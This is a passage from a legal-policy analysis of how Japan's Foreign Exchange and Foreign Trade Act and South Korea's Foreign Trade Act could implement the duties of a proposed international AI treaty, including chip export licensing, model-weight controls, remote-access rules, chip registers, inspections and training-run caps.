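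The equipment clause also covers sales within a country. When a Japanese manufacturer sells an etching machine to a factory in Japan, nothing crosses a border, so export licensing does not apply. A government would need some other power to stop the sale.

No article in the draft mentions servicing, but the duty includes it because chipmaking machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers, and a factory that can no longer buy new machines can keep its old ones running if the manufacturer maintains them. Sending a part abroad is an export, but a repair by an engineer who already lives near the factory, using parts from a local warehouse, may not count as one.

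Duty 3 is to control transfers of technology and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable computers can copy and run them. The technology half has some basis in Article VIII of the MIRI draft, which forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", including by teaching or publishing it. The drafters point to the American rules on deemed exports, which resemble Japan's, as one way to enforce this ban.

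The draft limits how much further training anyone may give models whose weights have been released, but it does not restrict exports of weights. Developers have already released the weights of many powerful models, and Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people using them. The precedent for controlling weights is a US rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Officials would normally have refused licences, except for exports to a list of trusted destinations that included Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The United States never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

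E-mailing model weights abroad is like e-mailing a technical drawing abroad, so the half of the duty that covers weights fits existing controls on technology fairly well. It would not affect weights that are already public.

### Computing power rented from abroad

Duty 4 is to control remote access to computing power. A company that cannot import advanced chips can rent them in another country's data centre and train its model there. Scher and colleagues discuss this only in their notes on Article VI. They would let outsiders keep renting because the CTB would be monitoring the chips, but say the parties could ban it.

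The United States now has a national version of this control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, released a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. It requires a licence if a company knows that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give certain foreign companies access to a large amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule covers access by companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a listed group of countries that includes China.

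BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 15,824. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the MIRI draft, monitoring starts at clusters of just over 16 H100s, about 1/47 of the BIS threshold.

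The American rule still applies after a chip has left the United States. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it then needs a licence. Operators that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain one, and the rule also covers data centres that train models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and who owns them, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops.

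Lawyers disagree more about whether BIS had the power to make the rule than about what it does. The agency had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS then issued the rule under the existing Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Other governments that copied the rule would face the same question. The chips stay where they are and only the customer is foreign, so it is uncertain whether a power to control exports is enough.

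A data centre in Seoul that rents out chips subject to US export controls must already follow the US rule. But South Korea could not rely on that rule to meet a treaty duty of its own, because American officials decide the licences and could change or withdraw the rule without asking the South Korean government.

### Registers, inspections and training limits

Duty 5 is to register chips and report their production and transfer. Under Article V of the MIRI draft, each party would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and send the CTB a register within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and the government would update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the duty would apply to universities and medium-sized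 companies as well as cloud providers. Owners could keep their chips, though those with small clusters might have to house them in someone else's building.

Article VI extends monitoring to chip factories. It aims to ensure that "all newly produced AI chips are immediately tracked and monitored" from fabrication until they are installed in a declared facility. Where tracking is not possible, production must stop. If South Korean law gave the government no way to make SK Hynix open its memory plants to monitoring, the treaty would oblige the government to halt the relevant production, and it would need a legal power to do that too. Only some of the transfers that companies would have to report cross a border, and owning or making a chip does not involve a border crossing.

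A state that started drafting its register law after ratification would probably miss the 120-day deadline. The drafters do not discuss this risk. They cite two American laws as precedents for regulating private industry, one on chemical weapons and one on substances that damage the ozone layer. Congress passed each law after the United States had ratified the corresponding treaty.

Duty 6 is to admit international inspectors. Under Article VII, "Parties accept continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at declared clusters, and inspectors may use cameras, power measurements and reruns of past computations. If they cannot establish what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. The drafters would prefer to build monitoring into the chips, but think secure versions are probably two to five years away.

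Inspectors could also visit undeclared sites. Under Article X, the Executive Council could order a "challenge inspection" on credible evidence, up to 20 times a year in any one country, and the government would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. A company or laboratory inside the country would have to let the inspectors onto private property and near its trade secrets. An export-control officer's power to check an exporter's records is much narrower.

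Duty 7 is to license or cap large domestic training runs. Article IV of the MIRI draft bans runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that training involves, and limits further training of models that predate the treaty to 10²³ FLOP. It would have banned the training run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, which took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer would need approval for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The government would report the run to the CTB beforehand, with all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve it in writing. The draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s because a cluster of that size can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴.

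A South Korean company that trains a model in South Korea, on its own chips and for its own customers, exports nothing, but its government would still have to be able to forbid the run. Belfield's scheme would give governments a commercial reason to pass rules allowing this, because a country without certified regulation would lose its supply of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes a proposed "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine training caps with chip registries and licences that chips must renew to keep working.

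### Penalties and information

Duty 8 is to punish breaches and share information with the treaty body. The MIRI draft expressly requires legislation only in Article IX, under which each party "enacts or amends legal statutes as necessary" to penalise forbidden research. Elsewhere the draft obliges governments not to permit certain conduct, such as training above the limit. In practice these obligations also call for legislation, because a government can hardly prevent private companies from doing something without a penalty, and all three constitutions require an act of parliament to authorise one.

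The requirement to set penalties is easiest to meet for unlicensed exports, which are already offences. Making a false entry in a chip register or running unapproved training may not yet be an offence.

Under the information part, the CTB would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so details of a Dutch or Japanese company's chips would reach both governments. A state would have to make sure its confidentiality rules allowed this. Article X would also oblige it to protect whistleblowers and to treat as void any non-disclosure agreement that silenced them, which goes well beyond export control.

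The eight duties do not include the research ban. The ban would cover advances in AI chip manufacturing and more efficient chip designs, which would include much of the development work at ASML, Samsung and the Japanese equipment makers. The other proposals concentrate on hardware and training. If the ban survived negotiations, it would need its own statute, and the affected companies would probably oppose it more strongly than anything else in the treaty.

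### A thinner treaty

An actual agreement may require very little of this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist, and the United States and China, which would have to lead it, have kept chips out of their talks. Before the September summit between Trump and Xi, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the proposed discussions, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

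Some analysts favour forms of US–China cooperation that would not need a chip licence. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice instead of an arms-control deal, and would exclude export controls. Sisson and Jiang, two scholars in a long-running US–China dialogue, suggest keeping AI away from nuclear command systems and opening a military hotline, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

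MIRI's own plan for reaching its treaty in stages also starts with modest steps. In the first two stages, the United States and China would make limited declarations about their AI hardware, exchange confidential information on their most consequential systems and data centres, and warn each other of very large training runs. Other countries could voluntarily report how many data centres and large models they have. A treaty that stopped there would keep only the reporting in duty 5, the information-sharing in duty 8, and a weaker form of duty 7 in which governments give notice of training runs without licensing them.

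Existing export-control law would help little with such a treaty, because almost nothing the treaty covered would cross a border. Governments might need no new law if disclosure were voluntary, but they would need the power to make companies report if the treaty required complete figures.

Chipmaking states could also make a limited agreement that covers only exports. It would keep duties 1 to 3, resemble the Wassenaar Arrangement and fit existing law much better. But China would have little reason to join an agreement whose main effect was to restrict its own supplies.

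The objection is a good guide to what governments might sign in the next year or two, but some are already adopting the stricter controls on their own. The American rule on remote access is one example. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, which would apply part of duty 5 at the national level.

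The table sorts the duties by how closely they resemble ordinary export control. Its last column refers to a treaty limited to the first two stages of MIRI's plan.

| Type | Duty | Does the regulated act cross a border? | Main basis | In a thin treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles ordinary export control | 1. License chip exports | Yes | MIRI draft, Articles V and VI | No |
| | 2. License exports and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Yes for exports, not always for servicing | MIRI draft, Article VI; servicing added | No |
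| | 3. Control transfers of technology and model weights | Usually | MIRI draft, Article VIII; US rule of January 2025 for weights | No |
| On the edge of export control | 4. Control remote access to computing power | The customer is foreign, but the chips stay put | Notes to MIRI draft, Article VI; US rule of November 2026 | No |
| | 5. Register chips and report their production and transfer | Only for transfers abroad | MIRI draft, Articles V and VI | Limited reporting |
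| | 8. Punish breaches and share information with the treaty body | Depends on the breach; information goes abroad | MIRI draft, Articles IX and X | Information only |
| Regulates conduct inside the country | 6. Admit international inspectors | No | MIRI draft, Articles VII and X | No |
| | 7. License or cap large training runs at home | No | MIRI draft, Article IV | Notice only |

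## Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act

Japanese Law Translation's *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949), the Japanese government's English version of the act after a 2017 amendment, covers payments, capital transactions and foreign investment in Japan as well as exports. FEFA's main export-control provisions, Articles 48 and 25, each contain a power to protect international security and a separate power to carry out treaties. The treaty powers would let Japan meet much of an AI agreement by cabinet order, as long as the activity involves a foreign country or a foreign party.

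### From the act to the licensing desk

Under Article 48(1), anyone exporting certain kinds of goods to certain regions needs a licence from METI's minister if the cabinet has designated those exports by order as likely to hinder international peace and security. The cabinet lists the goods and regions in Appended Table 1 of the Export Trade Control Order, which dates from 1 December 1949, the same day as the act.

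Item 7 of that table includes integrated circuits and the equipment for making or testing semiconductors, and item 8 covers computers and their parts. Both items refer to specifications that METI sets by ministerial order rather than giving performance figures, so METI can lower the threshold at which a chip is controlled without approval from the cabinet or the Diet.

A METI chart of the export rules places public notices and circulars below the ministerial orders. Notices set details such as the limits of exemptions, while circulars define terms and explain what an application must contain. The technology rules have a similar hierarchy, headed by another cabinet order, the Foreign Exchange Order.

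In 2023, METI extended export controls to more kinds of chipmaking equipment by amending the ministerial order, which ranks below the Act. Item 7 already covered equipment for making semiconductors, so the ministry only had to add specifications.

The government can also change the cabinet order itself quickly. Amendments published in the autumns of 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022 mostly took effect two months later. Between March 2022 and January 2023, when Japan was tightening sanctions over the war in Ukraine, six amendments took effect one week after publication. These intervals exclude time spent on drafting and consultation, but they suggest that the legal minimum for an order is very short.

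### Export approvals for treaties

Article 48(3) lets METI require a different kind of permission, an export "approval", where necessary for Japan to faithfully perform the treaties and other international agreements it has concluded. The other grounds are the balance of payments, the sound development of trade and the economy, international efforts for peace, and a special cabinet decision under Article 10. A cabinet order must again specify the goods.

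Appended Table 2 lists those goods, which include young eels, shiitake spawn, national treasures, counterfeit money and frozen clams bound for the United States. The table also implements the export provisions of several environmental treaties. One entry covers the substances in four annexes of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Others cover hazardous waste under the Basel Convention, dangerous chemicals under the Rotterdam Convention, mercury under the Minamata Convention, and plants and animals under the convention on trade in endangered species. A company needs METI's approval to export a listed refrigerant, although FEFA does not mention refrigerants.

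The cabinet can time an entry in the table to take effect on the day a treaty begins to bind Japan. In December 1993 it added hazardous waste with effect from 16 December, when the Basel Convention began to bind Japan. In July 2015 it added mercury with effect from the day the Minamata Convention would bind Japan, without having to name the date.

The Act's official English translation refers to treaties Japan has "signed", but the Japanese word, 締結した, means "concluded". Japan therefore could not enforce controls under the treaty power before ratifying, yet it would not want to ratify before the controls were ready. The cabinet can solve this problem by making the order early and postponing its effect until the day the treaty's duties begin.

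The environmental entries also depend on acts of the Diet. The hazardous-waste entry is partly defined by a 1992 act on trade in such waste, and the mercury entry refers to products defined in a 2015 act on mercury pollution. The government could restrict the exports by order, but the Diet still legislated for the wider problem.

The cabinet could probably add an AI agreement to Appended Table 2 in the same way. For example, a new entry could cover exports to all destinations of "chips and equipment listed in the annex to the agreement" from the day the agreement binds Japan. Table 1 would still suit chips with clear military uses. Table 2 would be better for ordinary phone processors, which MIRI's draft would also restrict, because the government would only have to show that the treaty required the control, not that each chip threatened international security.

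MIRI's draft would also require an international body to consent to each sale. The Export Trade Control Order provides a modest precedent by requiring METI to obtain the agriculture minister's consent before it approves exports of shiitake spawn or young eels. The cabinet might similarly require METI to obtain the treaty body's consent. But giving foreign officials a veto over a Japanese company's trade is a much larger step, and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau might want the act itself to authorise it. The government could answer that the Diet had already accepted the veto by approving the treaty.

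### The exhibition case and the purpose of the act

In November 1968 the organisers of a Japanese industrial exhibition in Beijing and Shanghai applied to export about 1,000 exhibits. In January 1969 the trade ministry, METI's predecessor, refused 19 of them, mostly electronic products. The exhibits fell under the controls of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their Cold War embargo on communist countries. Japan had joined in 1952, according to Aoi's *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* (2016).

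The Beijing exhibition went ahead without the 19 products, but the Chinese side cancelled the one in Shanghai. The organisers sued the Japanese state for ¥1 million, arguing that the refusal had damaged their reputation. The Courts of Japan publish the judgment, which sets out both sides' arguments at length.

The dispute was about FEFA's purpose. At the time, the government could restrict exports only as far as necessary for the balance of payments and the sound development of trade and the economy. The organisers argued that a strategic embargo had nothing to do with these aims. They said that if the government wanted to follow COCOM, whose rules were oral and secret, it should have concluded a treaty or passed a special law, which would have given the Diet a say.

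The state replied that the refusal was an economic decision, because breaking with COCOM risked losing American technology and damaging Japan's sales to the United States, which took more than 30% of its exports. This argument would let a government describe almost any promise to a major trading partner as economic.

The court dismissed the claim, but this did not in itself mean that the refusal was lawful, because the organisers had sued under the State Redress Act and relied on fault by the minister as well as an unlawful decision. Tagami and Morimoto's outline of legal problems in Japanese export control lists the case next to the limits of FEFA as an act that is not an export-control law. The Supreme Court of Japan (1975) avoided a similar argument in a criminal appeal, on the ground that the defendant's conviction did not depend on the COCOM list.

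The Diet amended FEFA after the Japanese company Toshiba Machine used false paperwork to sell the Soviet Union advanced machine tools that could make propellers for large vessels. According to Yamamoto's slides, the American government feared for its nuclear deterrent because the sale threatened its ability to track Soviet submarines. The sale became public in Japan in the spring of 1987, and the amendment took effect on 10 November that year.

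Transitional rules turned certain existing export approvals into licences under the new Article 48(1). The change did not apply to past conduct. The Tokyo District Court decided the Toshiba Machine case in March 1988 under the earlier versions of Articles 25 and 48, according to *The export and provision of machine parts and technology*, an English summary of the judgment.

Article 1 now includes "the maintenance of peace and security in Japan and in the international community" among the act's purposes, so a minister who refused to license a chip export for security reasons would no longer have to present the decision as economic policy. Article 48(3) would also allow the minister to rely directly on the treaty.

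But under Article 1, the government still pursues these purposes through the "minimum necessary management and coordination for foreign transactions". A register of chips in Japanese data centres or a cap on domestic training runs would not control a foreign transaction. If the cabinet tried to create either by order under FEFA, a company could object, much as the exhibition organisers did, that the government was using the act for something it does not cover.

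### Technology and services under Article 25

Article 25(1) requires a licence to provide listed technology in a foreign country, or for a resident of Japan to provide it to a non-resident. Residence depends mainly on where someone lives or works, whatever their nationality, so a foreigner settled in Japan is a resident and a Japanese employee seconded to an overseas subsidiary is not. Article 25(3) also lets METI control the shipment of documents and storage devices, and electronic transmissions from Japan, connected with such a transaction. Article 25(4) covers residents who broker deals in certain goods moving between foreign countries.

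The treaty power in Article 25(6) applies to "service transactions", which Article 25(5) defines as those "with the objective of providing labor or a benefit". If unrestricted services to non-residents would prevent Japan from performing a treaty it has concluded, the responsible minister may require permission for them under a cabinet order. Unlike Article 25(1), this power does not depend on whether the seller hands over technology, so it could cover repairs, consulting and computing time.

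The minister can also use the same power to contribute to international efforts for peace. According to CISTEC's *超訳 外為法* (2025), a plain-language guide to the act, the government relies on the treaty ground to carry out UN Security Council sanctions and on the peace ground for sanctions it coordinates with Western countries, such as those against Russia. Japan might therefore be able to base a control on a less formal AI arrangement that it never ratified.

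If neither ground applies, Article 10 lets the cabinet decide on measures that are particularly necessary for Japan's own peace and security. The government must seek the Diet's approval within 20 days of taking them, or early in the next session if the Diet is not sitting, and must end them promptly if the Diet refuses. Japan bans all trade with North Korea on this basis.

These examples are all sanctions against particular countries. An AI agreement would use Article 25(6) to require permanent licensing for part of an industry, covering customers in most of the world. The wording seems broad enough to allow this, but a company could argue that it goes beyond the "minimum necessary" control.

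### What Japan could do by order

The table separates established uses of FEFA from inferences about how its wording would apply to an AI agreement. Duties 6 and 7, on inspectors and training runs, mainly concern conduct inside Japan and would need other legislation.

| Duty | What Japan would need | Main provisions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. License chip exports | An order | Article 48(1) and (3) | Established for security; inferred for an AI treaty |
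| 2. License exports and servicing of chipmaking equipment | An order for exports and for most servicing by Japanese companies; a new law for sales inside Japan | Articles 48(1), 48(3) and 25(6) | Established for exports; inferred for servicing and domestic sales |
| 3. Control transfers of technology and model weights | An order for technology; probably an order for weights sent to foreign customers; a change to the act for a company's own copies abroad | Article 25(1), (3) and (6) | Established for technology; inferred for weights |
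| 4. Control remote access to computing power | An order for customers abroad; a change to the act for foreign-owned customers in Japan | Articles 6 and 25(6) | Inferred |
| 5. Register chips and report their production and transfer | An order for exported chips; a new law for chips that stay in Japan | Export Trade Control Order, Article 11 | Established for exports; inferred for the rest |
| 8. Punish breaches and share information with the treaty body | Nothing new for unlicensed exports; a new law for register offences, and probably for sharing data | FEFA's penalty chapter | Established for export offences; inferred for the rest |

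### Chips and chipmaking equipment

Japan could meet duty 1 almost entirely with its existing powers, but the cabinet would have to close some exemptions. Article 4 of the Export Trade Control Order exempts shipments of many listed goods, including chips, if they are worth no more than ¥1 million. The limit is ¥50,000 for more sensitive goods. The exemption does not apply to exports to Iran, Iraq or North Korea, or where the exporter has reason to suspect certain weapons uses. A leading AI chip costs several times ¥1 million, but a box of cheaper chips might fall under the limit.

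METI would also need new criteria for deciding applications, and it could issue them without going to the Diet. According to CISTEC's guide, officials consider whether the goods will reach the stated user, whether that user will actually use them and manage them properly, and whether the use could threaten peace and security. None of these criteria depends on whether the buyer's country has joined a treaty, but MIRI's draft requires a presumption that sales to treaty members are acceptable and sales to non-members are not.

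Catch-all controls would be of limited help, although the 2025 reform shows how far orders can reach. The reform followed a 2024 interim report by a government advisory council, according to CISTEC's journal (2025). Article 48(2) gives METI its new power over unlisted goods bound for trusted countries, and Article 25(2) gives it the same power over unlisted technology.

Catch-all controls depend on a possible link with weapons. Suppose a company in a trusted country wanted unlisted chips to train a commercial model larger than the treaty allowed. The training would breach the treaty, but the catch-all rules would not cover the chips if the training had no connection with weapons. The cabinet could avoid this problem by listing the chips in Appended Table 2, because approvals under that table do not depend on a military use.

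The same orders would cover exports of chipmaking equipment, including spare parts, under duty 2. The exemption for small shipments matters more here, since many replacement parts probably cost less than ¥1 million.

Repairs are harder to control. CISTEC gives the example of a company that sends an engineer abroad to fix a customer's equipment. Article 25(1) applies if the engineer teaches the customer how to do the repair, but not if the engineer does the work without passing on technical information, because there is then no technology transaction. Even when the engineer does teach the customer, METI exempts the minimum technology a buyer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair exported goods, unless the technology improves the goods' performance or is equivalent to design or manufacturing technology.

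Japan could probably control the repair itself under Article 25(6), because an engineer provides labour to a foreign customer. Article 5 extends the act to what employees of Japanese companies do abroad in the course of business, so a cabinet order could cover a technician who flies from Tokyo to a chip factory in Malaysia. But if the manufacturer had a Malaysian subsidiary with its own engineers and stock of parts, the subsidiary would be a non-resident and its local repairs would fall outside the order. The Diet would have to extend the act to foreign subsidiaries, or the agreement would have to leave their regulation to the countries where they operate. Japan would also need a new law if the agreement covered equipment sales within Japan, because Article 48 applies only to exports.

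### Technology and model weights

To meet duty 3 for technical drawings, process settings and training in using equipment, Japan would need to do little more than lengthen its control list. The cabinet and METI can add technologies under Article 25(1), as they add goods under Article 48(1).

Model weights fit this article less easily. Article 25(1) controls technology for the design, manufacture or use of "a specific kind of good", and FEFA defines goods as movable things. According to CISTEC, software counts as technical data, but a general-purpose model is not meant for designing, making or using any particular product. The government could argue that weights are software for using advanced computers, which are goods on the list, but this reading is rather strained because a user can run the computer without those weights.

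Article 25(6) is a better route, since a Japanese developer that sends weights to a foreign customer provides a benefit to a non-resident. The cabinet could require permission for the transaction without deciding whether weights are technology. If Japan wanted to control weights for security reasons without a treaty, the peace ground or Article 10 might be enough, but amending Article 25(1) would be clearer.

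The licence exemptions would also have to change. At present, nobody needs a licence to upload technology that anyone can download without restriction. If METI applied this exemption to controlled weights, a developer would need permission to send them to one company in Singapore but could legally publish them for anyone in the world to download. A chart in CISTEC (2024) shows that the Foreign Exchange Order allows METI to designate transactions that need no licence, so the ministry could probably narrow this exemption by itself.

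Controlling what a company does with its own weights is harder. CISTEC explains that storing information on a foreign server for one's own use is in principle not a "transaction", and neither is an exchange between employees of the same organisation. A developer in Tokyo could therefore copy its weights to its own server abroad without a licence. Article 25(3) covers transmissions only in connection with a transaction, so it would not apply. If the agreement required control over where companies kept their weights, the Diet would have to amend Article 25, because an order cannot remove a condition that the act imposes.

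Article 25 also does not cover most transfers inside Japan. The deemed-export rules cover residents who are contractually controlled by a foreign government or organisation, depend financially on a foreign government, or act on its instructions. They apply only to individuals. If one Japanese company sold its weights to another, neither the deemed-export rules nor the treaty power would apply.

### Rented computing power

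Under Article 25(1), METI can already control some services that run on remote servers. CISTEC's guide treats providing technical information by letting customers use software on a company's server as a transaction, even if they cannot download the software. But a data centre that rents out processors provides no technology of this kind, because the customer brings its own software and data and takes away the results.

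Japan could meet much of duty 4 through Article 25(6) instead. A data centre that provides computing time to a customer abroad is a resident providing a benefit to a non-resident. If the agreement obliged Japan to do so, a cabinet order could therefore require permission above a certain amount of computing power, much as the American rule does. The treaty ground would give the government a firmer basis than Article 48, which covers only goods that leave Japan.

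Article 6 treats a foreign company's office in Japan as a resident, even if the office has no legal power to represent the company. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips through a Tokyo office or a Japanese subsidiary, and the order would not apply. The American rule avoids this loophole because it is based on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

METI already treats some individual residents as non-residents because of their foreign ties, and it might try to close the loophole by extending this deemed-export approach to companies. But Article 6 expressly classifies these offices as residents, so an order or circular that treated them as non-residents would be vulnerable in court. Amending the act would be safer.

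The same distinction applies to data centres that Japanese companies run abroad. The order could cover a Malaysian branch of a Japanese company, because of Article 5, but not the sales of a separate Malaysian subsidiary.

### Registers and reports

METI already has some of the reporting powers that duty 5 requires. Article 11 of the Export Trade Control Order lets it demand necessary reports from anyone who has exported or wants to export goods, the producer of those goods, and others involved. METI can also attach conditions to a licence. According to CISTEC, these can require the exporter to report where the foreign buyer has installed the goods and how it is using them, or to obtain consent before the goods go to anyone else. Japan could use these powers to follow many chips after they leave the country.

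Japan also created the duty to report transfers of especially sensitive technologies without amending FEFA. Since December 2024, companies have had to report before signing certain contracts, such as those to invest in a foreign company or have it manufacture for them. The duty covers technologies that are not on the control list. Anyone who fails to report risks up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥500,000.

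A government that wanted to avoid a bill might model a chip register on this scheme. The register would cover exports and other dealings with foreign parties, but not a Japanese university that bought 200 AI chips from a Japanese distributor and kept them on campus, because the purchase would involve no foreign transaction. Article 11 would not apply either, since it lets METI collect reports only as needed to enforce the act's trade and exporter-compliance chapters and the order itself.

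A register limited to exported chips would therefore leave out most of what MIRI's draft requires. Japan would need new legislation, in FEFA or elsewhere, to require reports from domestic owners and from chipmakers that make chips for customers in Japan.

### Penalties and company data

For unlicensed exports, Japan could largely meet the first half of duty 8 with its existing law. According to CISTEC's guide, an individual who exports listed goods or technology without a licence faces up to seven years in prison and a fine of up to ¥20 million, or five times the value of the deal. A company faces a fine of up to ¥700 million if the offence relates to conventional weapons, the category that would probably apply to most chips. The maximum prison term rises to ten years for nuclear weapons and similar cases.

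METI can also ban offenders from trading, even if they were only negligent or prosecutors dropped the case. The ban can last up to three years for exports without a licence under Article 48(1), but only one year for most other breaches, which would include exports without a treaty-based approval. For services under Article 25(6), the limit is also one year, and the minister must find that the offender is likely to repeat the breach. Japan could carry out an AI treaty through the treaty powers, but these sanctions might be too weak to deter a large data-centre operator. The Diet would have to raise them and create an offence for false register entries about chips that stay in Japan.

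Whether METI could pass company data to the treaty body is less certain. Article 11 allows the ministry to collect reports for enforcement but does not provide for sending them to an international organisation or foreign governments. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China might see a Japanese chipmaker's customers, production volumes and delivery dates.

METI could make consent to disclosure a condition of export licences. The conditions must be the minimum necessary, however, and disclosing a shipment's destination would be easier to justify than disclosing a factory's total output. This method would also miss companies that never applied for a licence. A clause in the act would give METI clear authority to share data, and the Diet could use the same clause to limit how foreign governments used the data.

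## Korea's Foreign Trade Act

South Korea controls exports under the Foreign Trade Act, which also covers trade promotion and marks of origin. Like FEFA, the act lets the government restrict exports in order to carry out a treaty. It also lets the trade minister ask companies for data that a trade treaty requires. But it forbids officials from passing on companies' secrets without consent, which would be awkward if an AI agreement obliged South Korea to report on its memory-chip makers.

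### Act, decree and notice

The National Assembly passes the act, the president issues an enforcement decree under it, and the trade minister publishes notices under both. The control list is in the annexes of the Public Notice on Export and Import of Strategic Items. "Strategic items" are the goods and technologies that need an export licence for security reasons.

The trade ministry can change the notice quickly, without a vote in the Assembly. On 28 February 2025 it published an update that added 21 items and took effect the same day, according to Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea*. For a much larger revision, the ministry published a draft on 13 July 2026, invited comments until 12 August and planned to apply the new rules from 1 September, seven weeks after publishing the draft.

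The main licensing rule is in Article 19 of the Republic of Korea's *Foreign Trade Act* (English text, 2016). The minister designates strategic items after consulting other agencies, and anyone who exports one needs permission. The decree (Republic of Korea, English version, 2017) gives officials 15 days to decide, not counting time spent on inspections or on consulting "domestic or international agencies". MIRI's draft would give the treaty body at least 14 days' notice of each sale, and the Korean rule would leave room for that.

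Article 19 also requires exporters to get a "situational permission" for an unlisted item if they know or suspect that the buyer will use it for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. This is South Korea's version of catch-all control. The act lists warning signs, such as a buyer that refuses installation and training, or a transport company named as the final recipient.

The ministry has used this system widely against Russia and Belarus. The number of unlisted items that need a licence for Russia rose from 57 in 2022 to 1,402, according to *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Yoon & Yang. The additions include construction machinery and machine tools. But the system has the same weakness as Japan's for an AI agreement, because it depends on a possible link with weapons.

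### Two treaty powers

Article 5 lets the minister restrict or ban trade when necessary to perform "duties to maintain international peace and security under treaties on trade". The power covers more than physical goods, because the act defines trade to include services and electronic products specified by decree.

Under this wording, the treaty must concern trade and the duty must concern peace and security. A memory-chip maker could argue that an agreement to prevent superintelligence is not a trade treaty, particularly if most of its articles dealt with training runs and inspections. The government could reply that the articles on chip sales concern trade, whatever the rest of the treaty covers.

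Practice under Article 5 favours the government. One of the ministry's notices covers special trade measures to meet obligations for "maintaining international peace and security", closely following the article's wording. Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, describes the notice as a key tool for carrying out sanctions by the United Nations and allied countries. Few people would call the UN Charter a trade treaty, so the government seems to read the article broadly.

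Article 11 may be the safer choice. It lets the minister restrict or ban exports by public notice to fulfil obligations under treaties in general, and it mentions neither trade treaties nor security. Exporters of restricted goods need the minister's approval, and the minister can limit quantities, specifications and destinations. Banned exports include whale meat and natural granite, according to Kim, Kim and Kim (2025) in *Sanctions 2025*.

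This power resembles the treaty power in Article 48(3) of FEFA and would suit the same goods, such as ordinary phone processors.

Both powers refer to treaties that South Korea has concluded and promulgated. As under FEFA, the ministry could issue the notice early and delay its effect until the treaty bound the country. Under Article 3, the government must also apply a treaty's trade restrictions only as far as their purpose requires. A company could cite this if a notice went beyond the treaty.

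### Would the agreement have to join the list of regimes?

The main limit on Article 19 is that the minister must designate strategic items in accordance with "the international export control system", which a presidential decree defines. In the 2017 version, Article 32 of the decree lists seven members. Four are the informal export control regimes, namely the Wassenaar Arrangement and the groups for nuclear goods, missile technology, and chemical and biological goods. The other three are treaties, namely the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty.

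Under this text, the minister could not put a chip on the strategic list merely because an AI agreement required it. The president would first have to add the agreement to Article 32 by decree, which needs no vote in the Assembly. Article 32 already includes the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls exports but also makes states destroy their weapons and admit inspectors. A treaty capping training runs could therefore arguably be added too, even if export control were only part of it.

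The 2017 decree already names the Arms Trade Treaty, with a note that the date the entry takes effect has not been set. The government could likewise add an AI treaty before ratifying it, with the entry taking effect only once the treaty is in force.

The limit is probably looser now. According to the Chambers guide, a 2024 amendment to the decree gave South Korea a legal basis for its own controls, independent of the regimes, though the government had not used it by August 2025. The guide dates the amendment to July, but the list of amendments in the decree published by the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy (2024) has nothing between December 2023 and 8 October 2024, so the amendment is probably the October one. A decree cannot lift a limit that an act imposes, so the Assembly presumably loosened Article 19 as well when it amended the act that year.

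The July 2026 draft also suggests that the ministry might be able to list chips under an AI agreement without changing Article 32. According to *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), by the South Korean law firm BKL, the draft would align the control lists with the export control regimes "and comparable multilateral cooperation". An AI agreement with dozens of members would be an obvious example. Naming the agreement in the decree would still be wise, because it would remove an argument that exporters could raise in court.

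### Changes since 2024

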